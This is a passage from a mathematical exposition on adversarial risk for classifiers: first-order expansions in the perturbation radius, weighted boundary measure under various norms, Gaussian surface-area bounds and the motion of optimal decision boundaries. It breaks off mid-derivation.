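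The flat boundary between two Gaussians has no such dependence on dimension. Even for a sphere, the restriction to radii below R/d assumes that the data density changes little across the shells. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in every direction, and the boundary is a sphere of radius √(d − 1) around its centre. As the radius increases from there, the density falls at the same relative rate as the area grows. For large d, the shells at ε = 0.1 hold about 11.2 per cent of the data, and the linear estimate is 11.3 per cent. With 3,072 dimensions, ε = 0.1 is more than five times R/d. Whether the expansion applies therefore depends on the product of the density and the volume factor, and R/d is a safe limit only for densities that vary slowly.

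The derivation also required separate stretches of boundary to lie more than 2ε apart. The ten correctly labeled stripes from the work on robustness and accuracy are each 0.1 wide, so they meet this condition only for ε below 0.05. Up to ε = 0.05, the risk is 18ε, because each of the nine boundary points exposes a length ε on both sides. (The class densities jump at these points, a case that Bungert and Stinson analyse, so each point contributes 2 to the slope although the data density is 1.) At ε = 0.05 the shells have filled the eight inner stripes, and only the outer halves of the two end stripes remain. The slope then drops from 18 to 2, and the risk reaches 1 at ε = 0.1, where extending the first line would give an impossible probability of 1.8. A sudden drop in slope at a small radius is typical of a classifier with many thin regions.

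### Finite samples, gaps and thin data

The expansion applies to a distribution with a density, but a test set is a finite list of points. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the decision boundary. On n points, adversarial risk is the standard error rate plus the share of all n points that are correctly classified with a margin below ε. As ε grows from zero, this risk stays constant up to the smallest margin, then rises by 1/n for each margin ε passes, so its derivative at zero is always 0.

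We can measure a slope only when many test points fall within the shells. For the two Gaussians with m = 2, increasing ε from 0 to 0.1 raises the risk by about 0.006. With 10,000 test points, that is about 60 new errors, with a typical sampling error of 8. With 100 points, there is a 55 per cent chance of seeing no new errors, and someone might then conclude that the classifier is robust.

For a fixed boundary, the precision depends on the number of points in the shells, whatever the dimension. Fitting the boundary to the sample is much harder, because an unrestricted classifier can bend its boundary around individual points. Morris and colleagues guarantee that the best classifier on a sample is close to the Bayes classifier if the sample size is at least of order ε^(−Cd), with C between 3/2 and 3. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ points, ignoring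 constants.

Where the lowest achievable risk jumps as ε increases, its value depends on whether the adversary may move an input by exactly ε. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, consider two equally likely points with different labels. When ε is half the distance between them, the lowest achievable risk is 0 if every move must be shorter than ε, and 1/2 if moves of length ε are allowed. They prove that, for any data distribution, the two lowest risks are equal at all but countably many values of ε.

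A gap between the classes also makes the risk curve start flat, even with unlimited data. Let label-1 inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.4 and label-0 inputs uniform on the interval from 0.6 to 1, with equal shares. A threshold at 0.5 has zero risk until ε = 0.1. The risk then rises as 2.5(ε − 0.1) and reaches 1 at ε = 0.5. The weighted boundary measure is 0, so the width of the gap and the density at its edges matter instead.

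If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space around them, they have no density in the full space, so the expansion must use their density along the surface. Suppose a straight boundary crosses a line of data at an angle θ. An input at distance s from the crossing, measured along the line, is s sin θ from the boundary. The adversary can therefore affect inputs up to ε/sin θ from the crossing, and the slope of the risk in ε is the density along the line divided by sin θ. For a surface, the slope is the integral of this ratio over the set where the boundary crosses the surface.

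Place the earlier example with label probability x on a line in the plane, and let the boundary cross its midpoint. At a right angle, the adversarial risk is 0.25 + ε + ε², as before. At 30 degrees it is 0.25 + 2ε + 4ε², and at about 6 degrees the coefficient of ε is about 10. The standard risk stays the same because it depends only on where the boundary crosses the line. The tilt doesn't help an adversary who has to stay on the line. If the boundary runs parallel to the data at a small distance, the adversarial risk stays constant until ε reaches that distance, then jumps.

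*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) links greater vulnerability to a larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data. The paper's example is training on images whose extra resolution adds no useful detail. One possible reason for the link is that each surplus dimension gives the boundary another direction in which to tilt without affecting standard risk.

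### Other norms

Attacks on images often limit the largest change to any pixel value, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. To find the slope for a general norm, take a flat piece of boundary with unit normal ν. A move z brings an input closer to it by the component of z along ν. Over all moves of norm at most ε, the largest such component is ε‖ν‖\*, where

‖ν‖\* = the maximum of z·ν over all z of norm at most 1.

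This is the dual norm of ν. The shell has a Euclidean thickness of ε‖ν‖\*, so the coefficient of ε becomes

∫_∂A ρ ‖ν‖\* dS.

For a Euclidean adversary, the dual norm of ν is 1, which gives the earlier formula. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, |ν₁| + … + |ν_d|. This is 1 when the normal points along a coordinate axis and √d when all its components have the same absolute value. For an ℓ1 adversary, whose total change across coordinates is limited, the dual norm is the largest absolute value among the components of ν, which lies between 1/√d and 1.

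The table below compares three regions, each with perimeter 4, in data of constant density 1. The data represents a patch of a larger distribution.

| Region | Slope, Euclidean adversary | Slope, ℓ∞ adversary | Slope, ℓ1 adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with sides along the axes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disc | 4 | 5.09 | 3.60 |
| Square turned by 45 degrees | 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 |

Enlarging the first square by ε in ℓ∞ gives a square of side 1 + 2ε. The outer shell has area 4ε + 4ε² and the inner shell has area 4ε − 4ε², so their total area is exactly 8ε. The second-order terms cancel, as they do for smooth curves under a Euclidean adversary. This is consistent with the regularity condition that Morris and colleagues use for general norms, which counts the unit ball of the adversary's own norm as regular. For ℓ∞ in the plane, that ball is an axis-aligned square.

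Using the unweighted boundary measure for an ℓ∞ attack gives a straight graph with the wrong slope. In d = 3,072 dimensions, the slope can be wrong by a factor of √d ≈ 55, and for a normal in a random direction the factor is about 44. The same √d appears in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), which proves that the ℓ1 norm of the gradients grows in proportion to √d at the start of training for many standard architectures. The normal to a network's boundary is a gradient rescaled to length one, so the two results concern closely related quantities.

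Changing the norm doesn't require a new test of the boundary's regularity. Chambolle and colleagues proved that if the outer Minkowski content equals the perimeter for Euclidean distance, the corresponding weighted formula holds for every bounded convex set of moves with zero in its interior. For the two-sided content of the boundary, Fryš proved that if the expected formula holds for one such set of moves, it holds for all of them.

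These theorems also cover adversaries that can move inputs farther in one direction than in the opposite direction. Suppose an adversary can brighten each pixel by ε but darken it by only ε/2, and that brightening moves an input out of A. The adversary can then push label-1 inputs out of A from twice as far away as it can push label-0 inputs into A. The class-1 density therefore counts twice as much as the class-0 density in the slope, so the data density alone no longer determines the slope. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) leaves to future work how more general sets of perturbations affect boundary susceptibility and the best achievable error rates.

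### More than two classes

A classifier with K classes divides the input space into regions A₁, …, A_K. An input with label i is newly vulnerable if it lies in Aᵢ and within ε of another region. García Trillos and colleagues write the adversarial risk as the standard risk plus ε times a sum of nonlocal terms, one per class. For small ε and smooth densities, the term for class i tends to the boundary measure of Aᵢ, weighted by the density of class i alone.

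Every interface belongs to two regions. If Γᵢⱼ is the interface between Aᵢ and Aⱼ, the coefficient of ε is therefore

the sum over pairs i < j of ∫_Γᵢⱼ (wᵢρᵢ + wⱼρⱼ) dS.

A third class doesn't contribute, even if some of its inputs lie near Γᵢⱼ, because the classifier already gets them wrong on both sides. If the three classes make up 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the data at an interface between the first two, the interface's weight is 90 per cent of the data density. With two classes, the weight is always the full data density, so this distinction did not arise earlier.

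The geometry paper defines the pairwise boundary between classes i and j as the set where their scores are equal. For a network that chooses the class with the highest score, this set can be larger than Γᵢⱼ because it can include points where a third score is higher. The predicted class doesn't change across that part of the set, so the sum must exclude it.

Three regions can meet at a point in the plane, or in general along a set of dimension d − 2. Such a junction doesn't change the slope for a fixed classifier, because the points within ε of it have a volume of order ε². If three straight interfaces meet at 120 degrees, the two strips inside each region overlap in an area of ε²/√3, so the shells together have √3 ε² less area than a calculation from the interface lengths alone would give. This bends the graph slightly downward.

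Finding the best classifier is harder when several classes are within reach of each other. Suppose three equally likely points, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the adversary can move any two of them, but not all three, to a common location. A classifier that gives one definite answer everywhere must get one class wrong wherever a pair overlaps, so the adversary can make it misclassify at least two of the three points, for a risk of 2/3. A classifier that picks between the two possible classes with equal probability at each overlap has a risk of 1/2. García Trillos and colleagues note that allowing random answers may change the problem when there are more than two classes. For two classes, they show that some classifier with definite answers always achieves the lowest possible risk.

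The lowest achievable risk can also jump when the data move slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the adversary can move all three classes to a single location, and the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third class is just too far away to reach that location, the adversary can confuse only the first two classes, and the lowest risk is 1/3, however small the extra distance. Morris and colleagues hope that their estimates for boundaries with corners will help locate the best classifier near junctions, but they prove their results only for two classes.

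## Which boundaries the first-order term favours

If two classifiers have the same standard risk, the one with the smaller weighted boundary measure has the lower adversarial risk at every small enough ε. If their standard risks differ, the more accurate one is better at first. When it also has the larger weighted boundary measure, the two first-order estimates cross at

ε = (difference in standard risk) / (difference in weighted boundary measure).

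There are two ways to lower the weighted boundary measure: have less boundary, or run it through sparser data.

### Less boundary, or boundary in sparser data

In an example from García Trillos and Murray, removing part of the boundary barely increases the standard risk. Label-1 inputs form two Gaussian clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and label-0 inputs form two around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four clusters are equally common, and here each has unit variance. The Bayes boundary consists of the two coordinate axes and has a weighted measure of 0.484.

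Replacing the four stretches of axis within 0.3 of the origin with two parallel diagonal segments joins the label-0 regions. This shortens the boundary near the origin from 1.2 to 0.85 and lowers the weighted measure to 0.463. Standard risk rises by only 0.00004, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the origin. By the first-order estimates, the new boundary has lower adversarial risk than the original once ε exceeds 0.002.

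To see the effect of sparse data, suppose labels 0 and 1 are equally likely at every input within distance 1.1 of the origin. Outside this zone, inputs above the horizontal axis have label 1 and inputs below it have label 0. The boundary has to follow the axis up to the zone, but inside the zone g = 0, so every path the boundary can take across it has the same standard risk. Let the data density be 10 within distance 1 of the origin and 1 elsewhere, up to a common constant factor.

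| Route across the zone | Length | Largest curvature of its smooth parts | Weighted boundary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the cluster | 2.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Around it, on a half-circle of radius 1.05 | 3.4 | 0.95 | 3.4 |

The curved detour is about 1.5 times as long as the straight route through the cluster, but an adversary with a small radius gains only a sixth as many errors from it. A half-circle around a cluster has a smaller first-order term than a straight line through its centre whenever the cluster is more than π/2 (about 1.57) times as dense as its surroundings. In the plane, the boundary between two fixed points that minimises the first-order term is the path light would take through a medium with refractive index ρ, so it bends wherever ρ varies across it.

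### Short boundaries with high curvature

With uniform data the weighted boundary measure is just length, so one might expect a small value to imply low curvature. It doesn't. Take the wave

y = a sin(2πx/ℓ),

with amplitude a and wavelength ℓ. Its slope is (2πa/ℓ) cos(2πx/ℓ). A curve of small slope s is longer than its horizontal extent by a factor of about 1 + s²/2, and the average of cos² is 1/2, so the wave is longer than the straight line by a factor of about

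1 + π²a²/ℓ².

For a sine wave of amplitude a and wavelength ℓ, the curvature at a crest is the size of the second derivative there, 4π²a/ℓ². If a and ℓ shrink together with a = ℓ/20, the wave stays about 2.4 per cent longer than the straight line, but its peak curvature rises from about 2 at ℓ = 1 to about 20 at ℓ = 0.1 and about 200 at ℓ = 0.01. If the amplitude shrinks faster, for example as ℓ^(3/2), the extra length tends to zero and the curvature still grows without limit.

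With uniform data and coin-flip labels, the penalty for such a boundary stays small even at larger radii, where the linear approximation fails. The two shells together never have more area than 2ε times the length of the curve, so the wave's extra risk is at most 2.4 per cent above the line's at any ε. At ε = 10ℓ it is only about half a per cent above, because the shells are wide enough to cover the ripples.

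A tiny disc is a cruder example of the same point. If a classifier assigns label 1 to a disc of radius 0.001 inside its label-0 region, the disc adds a boundary with curvature 1,000 and length about 0.006. In d dimensions, as a ball's radius r shrinks, its mean curvature grows like 1/r and its surface area falls like r^(d−1).

A small first-order term therefore does not limit how curved a decision boundary can be, and lowering the term can even add curvature. In both the shortcut between the four clusters and the detour around the dense disc, the boundary starts as two straight lines and ends as two bent ones.

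### How the term changes when the boundary moves

Curvature enters when we ask which small movement of a boundary lowers its weighted measure. Move each boundary point x to x + tψ(x)ν(x), where ψ is the speed at x, positive outwards and negative inwards. Before the move, a small patch of area dS contributes ρ dS. Two things change, to first order in t:

- the density at the patch becomes ρ + tψ ∂_νρ;
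- the area of the patch becomes (1 + tψH) dS, by the volume factor J at distance tψ.

If neighbouring points move at different speeds, the patch also tilts. A tilt of slope t|∇ψ| enlarges it only by a factor of about 1 + t²|∇ψ|²/2, which doesn't affect the first-order rate. Multiplying the two changes and keeping the terms in t gives the rate of change of the weighted boundary measure at t = 0:

∫_∂A ψ (∂_νρ + ρH) dS.

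With ψ = 1, this is the unit-speed formula from the derivation of the expansion. García Trillos and Murray interpret its two parts separately. Moving the boundary against ∂_νρ takes it "downhill" towards lower density, and moving it against H shortens it by pulling in the bulges and filling the dents.

Moving a boundary to where the data are less dense can make it longer. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane, and the boundary is a circle of radius r around its centre. The weighted measure is r·exp(−r²/2). On the circle, ∂_νρ = −rρ and H = 1/r, so the formula gives a rate of (1 − r²)·exp(−r²/2) for outward motion, which matches the derivative of the weighted measure. The weighted measure therefore falls when a circle with r < 1 shrinks and when a circle with r > 1 expands, even though expansion lengthens the boundary. It is 0.61 at r = 1 and 0.27 at r = 2.

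The formula also explains why flattening the wave saves so little length even though its curvature is enormous. Lowering the crests and raising the troughs at unit speed shortens the wave at a rate of about 2π²a/ℓ² per unit of horizontal extent. For a = ℓ/20 and ℓ = 0.01, that rate is 99. But the wave is flat after a displacement of only 0.0005, so the total saving is still about 2.4 per cent.

A boundary is stationary if the rate is zero for every choice of ψ, which requires

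H = −∂_ν log ρ.

When the data density is uniform, the right-hand side is zero. Otherwise, a stationary boundary has to curve wherever the density changes across it. Bungert and colleagues use the same combination of curvature and log density as the velocity of their weighted mean curvature flow. Their normal points inwards, so their density term has a minus sign.

Moving the boundary also changes standard risk, at the rate ∫ψg dS. On the Bayes boundary, g = 0, so a small movement can reduce the weighted boundary measure without changing standard risk to first order. The best boundary therefore moves away from the Bayes boundary as soon as ε is positive.

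### The least boundary for Gaussian data

A constant classifier has no boundary, so we fix the share of the data that a classifier must label 1 and ask how small the weighted boundary measure can be. The exact minimum is known when the inputs, with both classes pooled, follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The weighted boundary measure is then the Gaussian surface area.

A half-space whose flat boundary lies at distance t from the centre has Gaussian surface area φ(t) in every dimension, because the density integrates to 1 along the other directions. Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, proved that no region with the same mass does better, and Sudakov and Tsirelson found the result independently. Borell's theorem covers shells of any thickness. If A has mass Φ(α), then for every ε > 0

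mass of A enlarged by ε ≥ Φ(α + ε),

and the part of A more than ε from its complement has mass at most Φ(α − ε). Half-spaces attain equality in both.

The proof uses an observation of Poincaré. If a point is drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √n in n dimensions, the distribution of its first d coordinates approaches a standard Gaussian as n grows. An older inequality shows that, among sets of equal area on the sphere, a round cap gains the least area when enlarged. In the limit, a cap corresponds to a half-space, and the sphere is so nearly flat locally that distances carry over.

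These inequalities set a lower bound on the slope of adversarial risk. A classifier that assigns label 1 to half of the data has a slope of at least φ(0) = 0.399, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. The bound is 0.18 if the classifier assigns label 1 to 10 per cent of the data, and 0.027 if it assigns it to 1 per cent. In high dimensions, a ball that holds half the data has a slope of about 0.56, which is 41 per cent more than that of a half-space holding the same share.

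At larger radii, Borell's inequalities bound the boundary susceptibility from below by Φ(α + ε) − Φ(α − ε), which is 95 per cent for an even split and ε = 2. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input has length 55, so for every classifier that splits the data evenly, an adversary can push at least 95 per cent of inputs across the boundary by moving them less than 4 per cent of that length. By the inequality of Zhang, Peng and Yang, the adversarial risk of such a classifier is at least 0.47 above the standard risk of the Bayes classifier.

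Flat boundaries are not optimal in general. Bobkov and Houdré (1999), in *Characterization of Gaussian Measures by the Isoperimetric Property of Half-Spaces*, considered data with two or more independent coordinates that share one distribution. They showed that if the half-spaces x₁ ≤ c have the least boundary for their mass, that distribution must be Gaussian. The property fails, for example, for uniform data on the unit square. A vertical line that cuts off a tenth of the square has length 1, while a quarter-circle around a corner cuts off the same area with length 0.56. The quarter-circle is shorter than the line for any share of the area below 1/π.

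### The most boundary, by class of region

The slope has no upper limit unless we restrict the region, since a sufficiently wiggly boundary can have arbitrarily large surface area. *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area* (Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008) collects bounds for several classes. A half-space has surface area at most φ(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. (The paper's introduction gives √(2/π), twice the value from its own calculation.) Balls of any radius and centre have at most 1, and so do cones with their apex at the origin. A region built from others by unions, intersections or other logical operations has at most the sum of their surface areas.

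For an intersection of k half-spaces, bounding each face separately and adding the results gives a bound of k/√(2π) on the surface area. Nazarov proved a bound of √(2 ln k) + 2, which is much smaller for large k, and Klivans and colleagues report the proof. Nazarov splits the faces by their distance h from the origin. The density is so low beyond √(2 ln k) that each face there has surface area at most 0.4/k, so together these faces contribute less than 1. For the nearer faces, Nazarov uses the fact that the integral of φ_d/(h + 1) over the boundary of any convex region containing the origin is at most 1, where φ_d is the Gaussian density. Since h + 1 is at most √(2 ln k) + 1 on these faces, their total surface area is also at most √(2 ln k) + 1.

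Ball proved in 1993 that the Gaussian surface area of a convex region is at most 4d^(1/4), even if the region has infinitely many faces, and Nazarov showed in 2003 that the power 1/4 cannot be lowered. Nadimpalli and Pascale (2025), in *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited*, give a shorter proof of the lower bound. They intersect a huge number of randomly oriented half-spaces, each with its boundary at distance r = d^(1/4) from the origin. If the region expands about the origin by a factor of 1 + t, a boundary point x moves outwards by t(x·ν). On every face x·ν = r, so the region gains mass at a rate of r times its surface area. With a suitable number of half-spaces, the expected rate is at least about e^(−5/4)√d, so the expected surface area is at least about 0.29 d^(1/4).

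In *Grokability in five inequalities*, Ivanisvili and Xie (2026) raised the constant from 0.29 to 0.313 by retuning Nazarov's construction in conversations with the language model Grok. The best upper bound they cite, due to Raič, is √(2/π) + 0.59(d^(1/4) − 1). *On the reverse isoperimetric inequality in Gauss space* (2025) notes that the shape of the maximising region seems to be unknown in every fixed dimension.

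Nazarov's region also shows that the first-order term does not measure curvature. The region has flat faces and bends only at its edges, yet its slope grows without limit as d increases. A sphere that encloses half the data has a mean curvature of about √d everywhere, but its slope stays near 0.56.

A polynomial threshold classifier predicts label 1 where a polynomial of degree q is positive, and this region can be far from convex. Kane (2009), in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials*, proved that its Gaussian surface area is at most q/√(2π) in any number of dimensions. A product of q different linear functions without constant terms attains this bound, because its boundary is q hyperplanes through the origin.

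Kane's proof counts sign changes along the loop X cos θ + Y sin θ, where X and Y are independent standard Gaussian points. Every point on the loop is also standard Gaussian, and a polynomial of degree q changes sign at most 2q times around it, so a short step of angle θ changes the prediction with probability at most qθ/π. For small θ, such a step is nearly the same as adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation θ to every coordinate, which changes the prediction with probability about √(2/π)·θ times the surface area. The surface area is therefore at most q/√(2π). Since a ball is a polynomial threshold of degree 2, this improves the limit for balls from 1 to 0.80.

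An adversary of radius ε can change the predictions on a share of inputs equal to 2ε times the boundary's surface area. The noise formula then implies that noise with standard deviation s per coordinate changes as many predictions as an adversary with ε = 0.4s. In 3,072 dimensions, that noise has a typical length of 55s, about 140 times the adversary's radius.

| Region | Upper bound on the slope | Value for d = 3,072 |
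|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1/√(2π) | 0.40 |
| Ball | 2/√(2π) | 0.80 |
| Polynomial threshold of degree 10 | 10/√(2π) | 4.0 |
| Intersection of 20 half-spaces | √(2 ln 20) + 2 | 4.4 |
| Any convex region | √(2/π) + 0.59(d^(1/4) − 1) | 4.6 |

These are worst cases within each class, and ε is measured in standard deviations of the data. At ε = 0.01, a slope of 4.6 adds about 0.046 to the risk.

Combining linear classifiers by vote can produce a much larger surface area than intersecting them. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) treats classifiers that predict 1 if at least k of m half-spaces contain the input, with k at most m/2. Their surface area is at most of order k√(log(m/k)), and some examples reach order k + √(k log(m/k)) when m is no larger than the dimension. With k = 1, both expressions reduce to order √(log m). With k = m/2, both are of order m, so the slope for a majority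 vote can grow in proportion to the number of voters.

### Unequal variances and other distributions

Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction. For Gaussian data with covariance matrix Σ, Nazarov showed that the largest slope of a convex region lies between two constant multiples of ‖Σ⁻¹‖_F^(1/2), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (2026) makes the upper constant explicit. For the identity matrix, ‖Σ⁻¹‖_F^(1/2) equals d^(1/4), as before. If the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it stays below 1.14 in any number of dimensions. A single direction with standard deviation 0.01 raises it to at least 100, and a flat boundary across the middle of that direction has a slope of 40. Boundaries therefore have larger slopes when they cut across directions in which the data hardly vary.

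The same source defines the maximum over shells of every width, so the bound also holds for large ε. An enlarged convex region is still convex, and its mass cannot grow faster than the maximal slope.

The limits are looser outside the Gaussian family. In *On the maximal perimeter of isotropic log-concave probability measures*, Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) study densities whose logarithm is concave, scaled so that the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Uniform data on a cube are one example. They prove that the weighted boundary measure of a convex region is at most a constant times d^(3/2), down from the previous bound of order d². A bound of order d^(1/4) would be far too small here, because a region that stops just short of the cube's faces has a weighted boundary measure of about 0.58d, or nearly 1,800 in 3,072 dimensions.

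### Surface area and the difficulty of learning

For Gaussian data, the slope of adversarial risk also limits how hard a region is to learn. Klivans and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns from labeled examples, even if the labels are noisy, and comes within δ of the lowest error achievable by any region of surface area at most S. It runs in time d^O(S²/δ⁴). Noise seldom moves an input across the boundary of a region with little surface area, so a low-degree polynomial approximates the region well, and the algorithm fits such a polynomial. They also proved that, over a wide range of S, any algorithm needs a number of examples exponential in S² to reach a certain fixed accuracy.

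Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, lowered the sufficient degree from order S²/δ⁴ to order S²/δ², up to a logarithmic factor. For half-spaces, the degree depends only on δ. For convex regions, where S can reach order d^(1/4), the degree is of order √d/δ², again up to a logarithmic factor.

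## Tracking the best boundary as the radius grows

The best boundary usually moves away from the Bayes boundary as soon as ε is positive. We can find its new position by looking for a boundary where no small movement lowers the adversarial risk.

### The condition in one dimension

Suppose inputs are single numbers and A is a collection of intervals. Let b be the right end of one of them. Near b, the adversary can force an error on label-0 inputs below b + ε and on label-1 inputs above b − ε. If b moves right by a small amount δ, the adversary gains the label-0 inputs in a strip of width δ at b + ε and loses the label-1 inputs in a strip of width δ at b − ε. At the best b the gain and the loss are equal:

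w₁ρ₁(b − ε) = w₀ρ₀(b + ε).

At a left endpoint a, the condition is w₁ρ₁(a + ε) = w₀ρ₀(a − ε). García Trillos and Murray derived both conditions and differentiated them to follow each endpoint as ε grows. The point b + ε moves at speed db/dε + 1 and the point b − ε at speed db/dε − 1. The two sides of the condition stay equal only if

db/dε = −[w₀ρ₀′(b + ε) + w₁ρ₁′(b − ε)] / [w₀ρ₀′(b + ε) − w₁ρ₁′(b − ε)].

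At ε = 0 this reduces to −ρ′(b)/g′(b). The density gap g changes from negative to positive at a right endpoint, so g′(b) is positive and b moves towards lower data density. It moves faster where g′ is small, because moving it there adds little standard risk. Each endpoint has its own equation, which a standard numerical solver can solve without searching over classifiers.

In the authors' example, the two labels are equally common. Label-1 inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and label-0 inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. For these densities the conditions are quadratic equations, with solutions

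a(ε) = [−2 − 5ε − 4√((1 + ε)² + 1.5 ln 2)]/3,

b(ε) = [−2 + 5ε + 4√((1 − ε)² + 1.5 ln 2)]/3.

The left end starts moving left at speed 2.60 and the right end starts moving right at speed 0.73. At ε = 0.5 the interval runs from −3.92 to 1.68 and has an adversarial risk of 0.327, compared with 0.346 for the Bayes interval.

Unequal class shares can also make a boundary move. Take the two unit-variance Gaussians used to test the expansion, with label 1 centred at −m and label 0 at m, and let the shares differ. The best threshold is

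b(ε) = ln(w₁/w₀) / (2(m − ε)).

The best boundary stays at 0 as ε grows if the two labels are equally common. If 90 per cent of inputs have label 1 and m = 2, it moves from 0.55 at ε = 0 to 1.10 at ε = 1. Moving the boundary from 0.55 to 1.10 lowers the adversarial risk at ε = 1 from 0.087 to 0.070. The adversary's success rate falls from 6.1 to 1.8 per cent on inputs from the common class, label 1, but rises from 33 to 54 per cent on inputs from the rare class, label 0.

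### Proving that no other classifier is better

The endpoint conditions only rule out improvements by small movements. A completely different classifier might still have a lower risk. García Trillos and Murray proved that this does not happen at small radii, under three assumptions:

- both class densities have continuous derivatives;
- the class densities are equal and positive at only finitely many points;
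- their slopes differ at each of these points.

Then, for every ε up to some ε₀ > 0, the endpoints that start at the Bayes boundary and follow the differential equations give a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk.

The proof needs a lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for every classifier. If a label-0 input and a label-1 input are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the same point between them. The classifier gives only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. If we can pair a mass m of label-0 inputs with an equal mass of label-1 inputs in this way, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least m. Finding the largest such m is a problem in optimal transport, which studies the best way to match one distribution of mass to another. Earlier work had shown that the largest m equals the lowest achievable risk when the classes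 are equally common. García Trillos and Murray extended the result to classes that are not equally common by pairing the data distribution with a copy of itself that has the labels swapped.

They then constructed a pairing whose mass equals the risk of the classifier from the differential equations. Near a right endpoint b it works as follows:

1. Start with the label-1 inputs at b − ε and the label-0 inputs at b + ε. By the endpoint condition their densities are equal, and they are exactly 2ε apart.
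2. Pair inputs leftwards from both starting points. Label 1 is denser on this side, so the label-0 position has to move further to collect the same mass. The distance between partners shrinks until it reaches zero at some point r.
3. Pair rightwards from the same two points. Label 0 is now denser, so the label-1 position catches up, and the distance reaches zero at a point r̃.
4. Outside the interval from r to r̃, pair inputs of the two labels that are at the same place, until the rarer label there runs out.

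In every pair, the adversary can make the classifier misclassify exactly one of the two inputs. No unpaired input is vulnerable, so the paired mass equals the adversarial risk, and no classifier can have a lower one.

For inputs x distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 with label probability x, the threshold stays at 0.5 because ρ is constant. At ε = 0.1, the interval from r to r̃ runs from 0.168 to 0.832. The pairing matches a mass of 0.332 from each class inside this interval and 0.014 at each end, for a total of 0.36, which equals the adversarial risk of the threshold.

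In this example the interval extends √(ε(1 + ε)) to each side of the threshold, which is much further than ε when ε is small. It reaches the ends of the data at ε = 0.207. At that radius the threshold's risk, 0.25 + ε + ε², reaches one half, the risk of a constant classifier (one that always gives the same answer). For larger ε the constant classifier has lower risk, although the threshold still satisfies the endpoint condition.

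Similarly, García Trillos and Murray expect the construction to stop working when the pairing intervals of two neighbouring endpoints meet, at which point the best classifier may gain or lose an interval. Their differential equations only move existing endpoints, so they cannot add or remove an interval.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a simple procedure for finding all the optimal classifiers for a family of one-dimensional distributions. In many of the paper's examples, these classifiers' boundaries lie near the Bayes boundary. Frank also proves that some kinds of regularity improve as the radius grows.

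For the two Gaussians of equal variance, a simpler argument covers every ε below m. The adversary can shift label-0 inputs left by ε and label-1 inputs right by ε, which leaves two Gaussians centred at m − ε and −(m − ε). The Bayes classifier for these shifted Gaussians has threshold b(ε) and the lowest possible risk on the shifted data.

### The velocity of a curved boundary

In higher dimensions the same argument applies at each boundary point x, except that the outer and inner edges of the shells differ in area from the boundary by the factors J(x, ε) and J(x, −ε). The exact condition is therefore

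w₁ρ₁(x − εν)(1 − εκ₁)⋯(1 − εκ_{d−1}) = w₀ρ₀(x + εν)(1 + εκ₁)⋯(1 + εκ_{d−1}).

It holds at the boundary points of an optimal region whose boundary is smooth enough for the foot-point coordinates to work out to a distance of 2ε. Subtracting the left side from the right and keeping terms up to first order in ε gives

g + ε(∂_νρ + ρH) = 0.

To turn this into a velocity, let the best boundary lie at a distance εv outside the Bayes boundary. The gap is zero on the Bayes boundary, so at that distance it is about εv ∂_νg. The condition then requires

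v = −(∂_νρ + ρH) / ∂_νg.

On the Bayes boundary the denominator equals |∇g|, which is positive, so the boundary moves in the direction that lowers its weighted measure.

García Trillos and Murray print this formula with the denominator reversed, as the class-1 slope minus the class-0 slope, an error that remains in the 2022 journal version. With that sign, the boundary would move towards dense data and bulges would grow. Their one-dimensional equation, ball example and theorem for higher dimensions all agree with the sign used here.

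In the d-dimensional version of the ball example, ρ is constant, and the Bayes sphere of radius 1/2 has H = 2(d − 1) and ∂_νg = 2ρ, so v = −(d − 1). The best disc in the plane therefore starts to shrink at speed 1, and the best ball in three dimensions at speed 2. In 3,072 dimensions the speed would be 3,071, and linear extrapolation would shrink the ball to nothing by ε ≈ 0.00016. A correct velocity at ε = 0 can therefore apply only to extremely small perturbation radii.

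García Trillos and Murray also prove a global result in higher dimensions. Suppose the full equation of motion has a smooth solution up to some positive ε, the class densities have bounded second derivatives, and ∂_νg stays above some positive number along the Bayes boundary. Then the solution is a best classifier for all small enough ε. The proof pairs inputs along each normal to the moved boundary, using class densities multiplied by J, which reduces the problem to one dimension along each normal.

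The theorem assumes that the smooth solution exists. For positive ε, the equation of motion contains the rates at which the normals and curvatures change with ε, and these rates depend on how the velocity varies along the boundary. The authors suspect that a solution exists for small ε, but did not prove it. The condition on ∂_νg fails in their example with four Gaussian clusters because the Bayes boundary crosses itself at the origin, where the gradient of g is zero and the velocity formula would divide by zero.

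### The same motion from an explicit penalty

Now remove the adversary and choose A to minimise

standard risk + ε × weighted boundary measure.

At a minimum, no small movement of the boundary may change this total to first order. With the earlier formulas for a moving boundary, this gives

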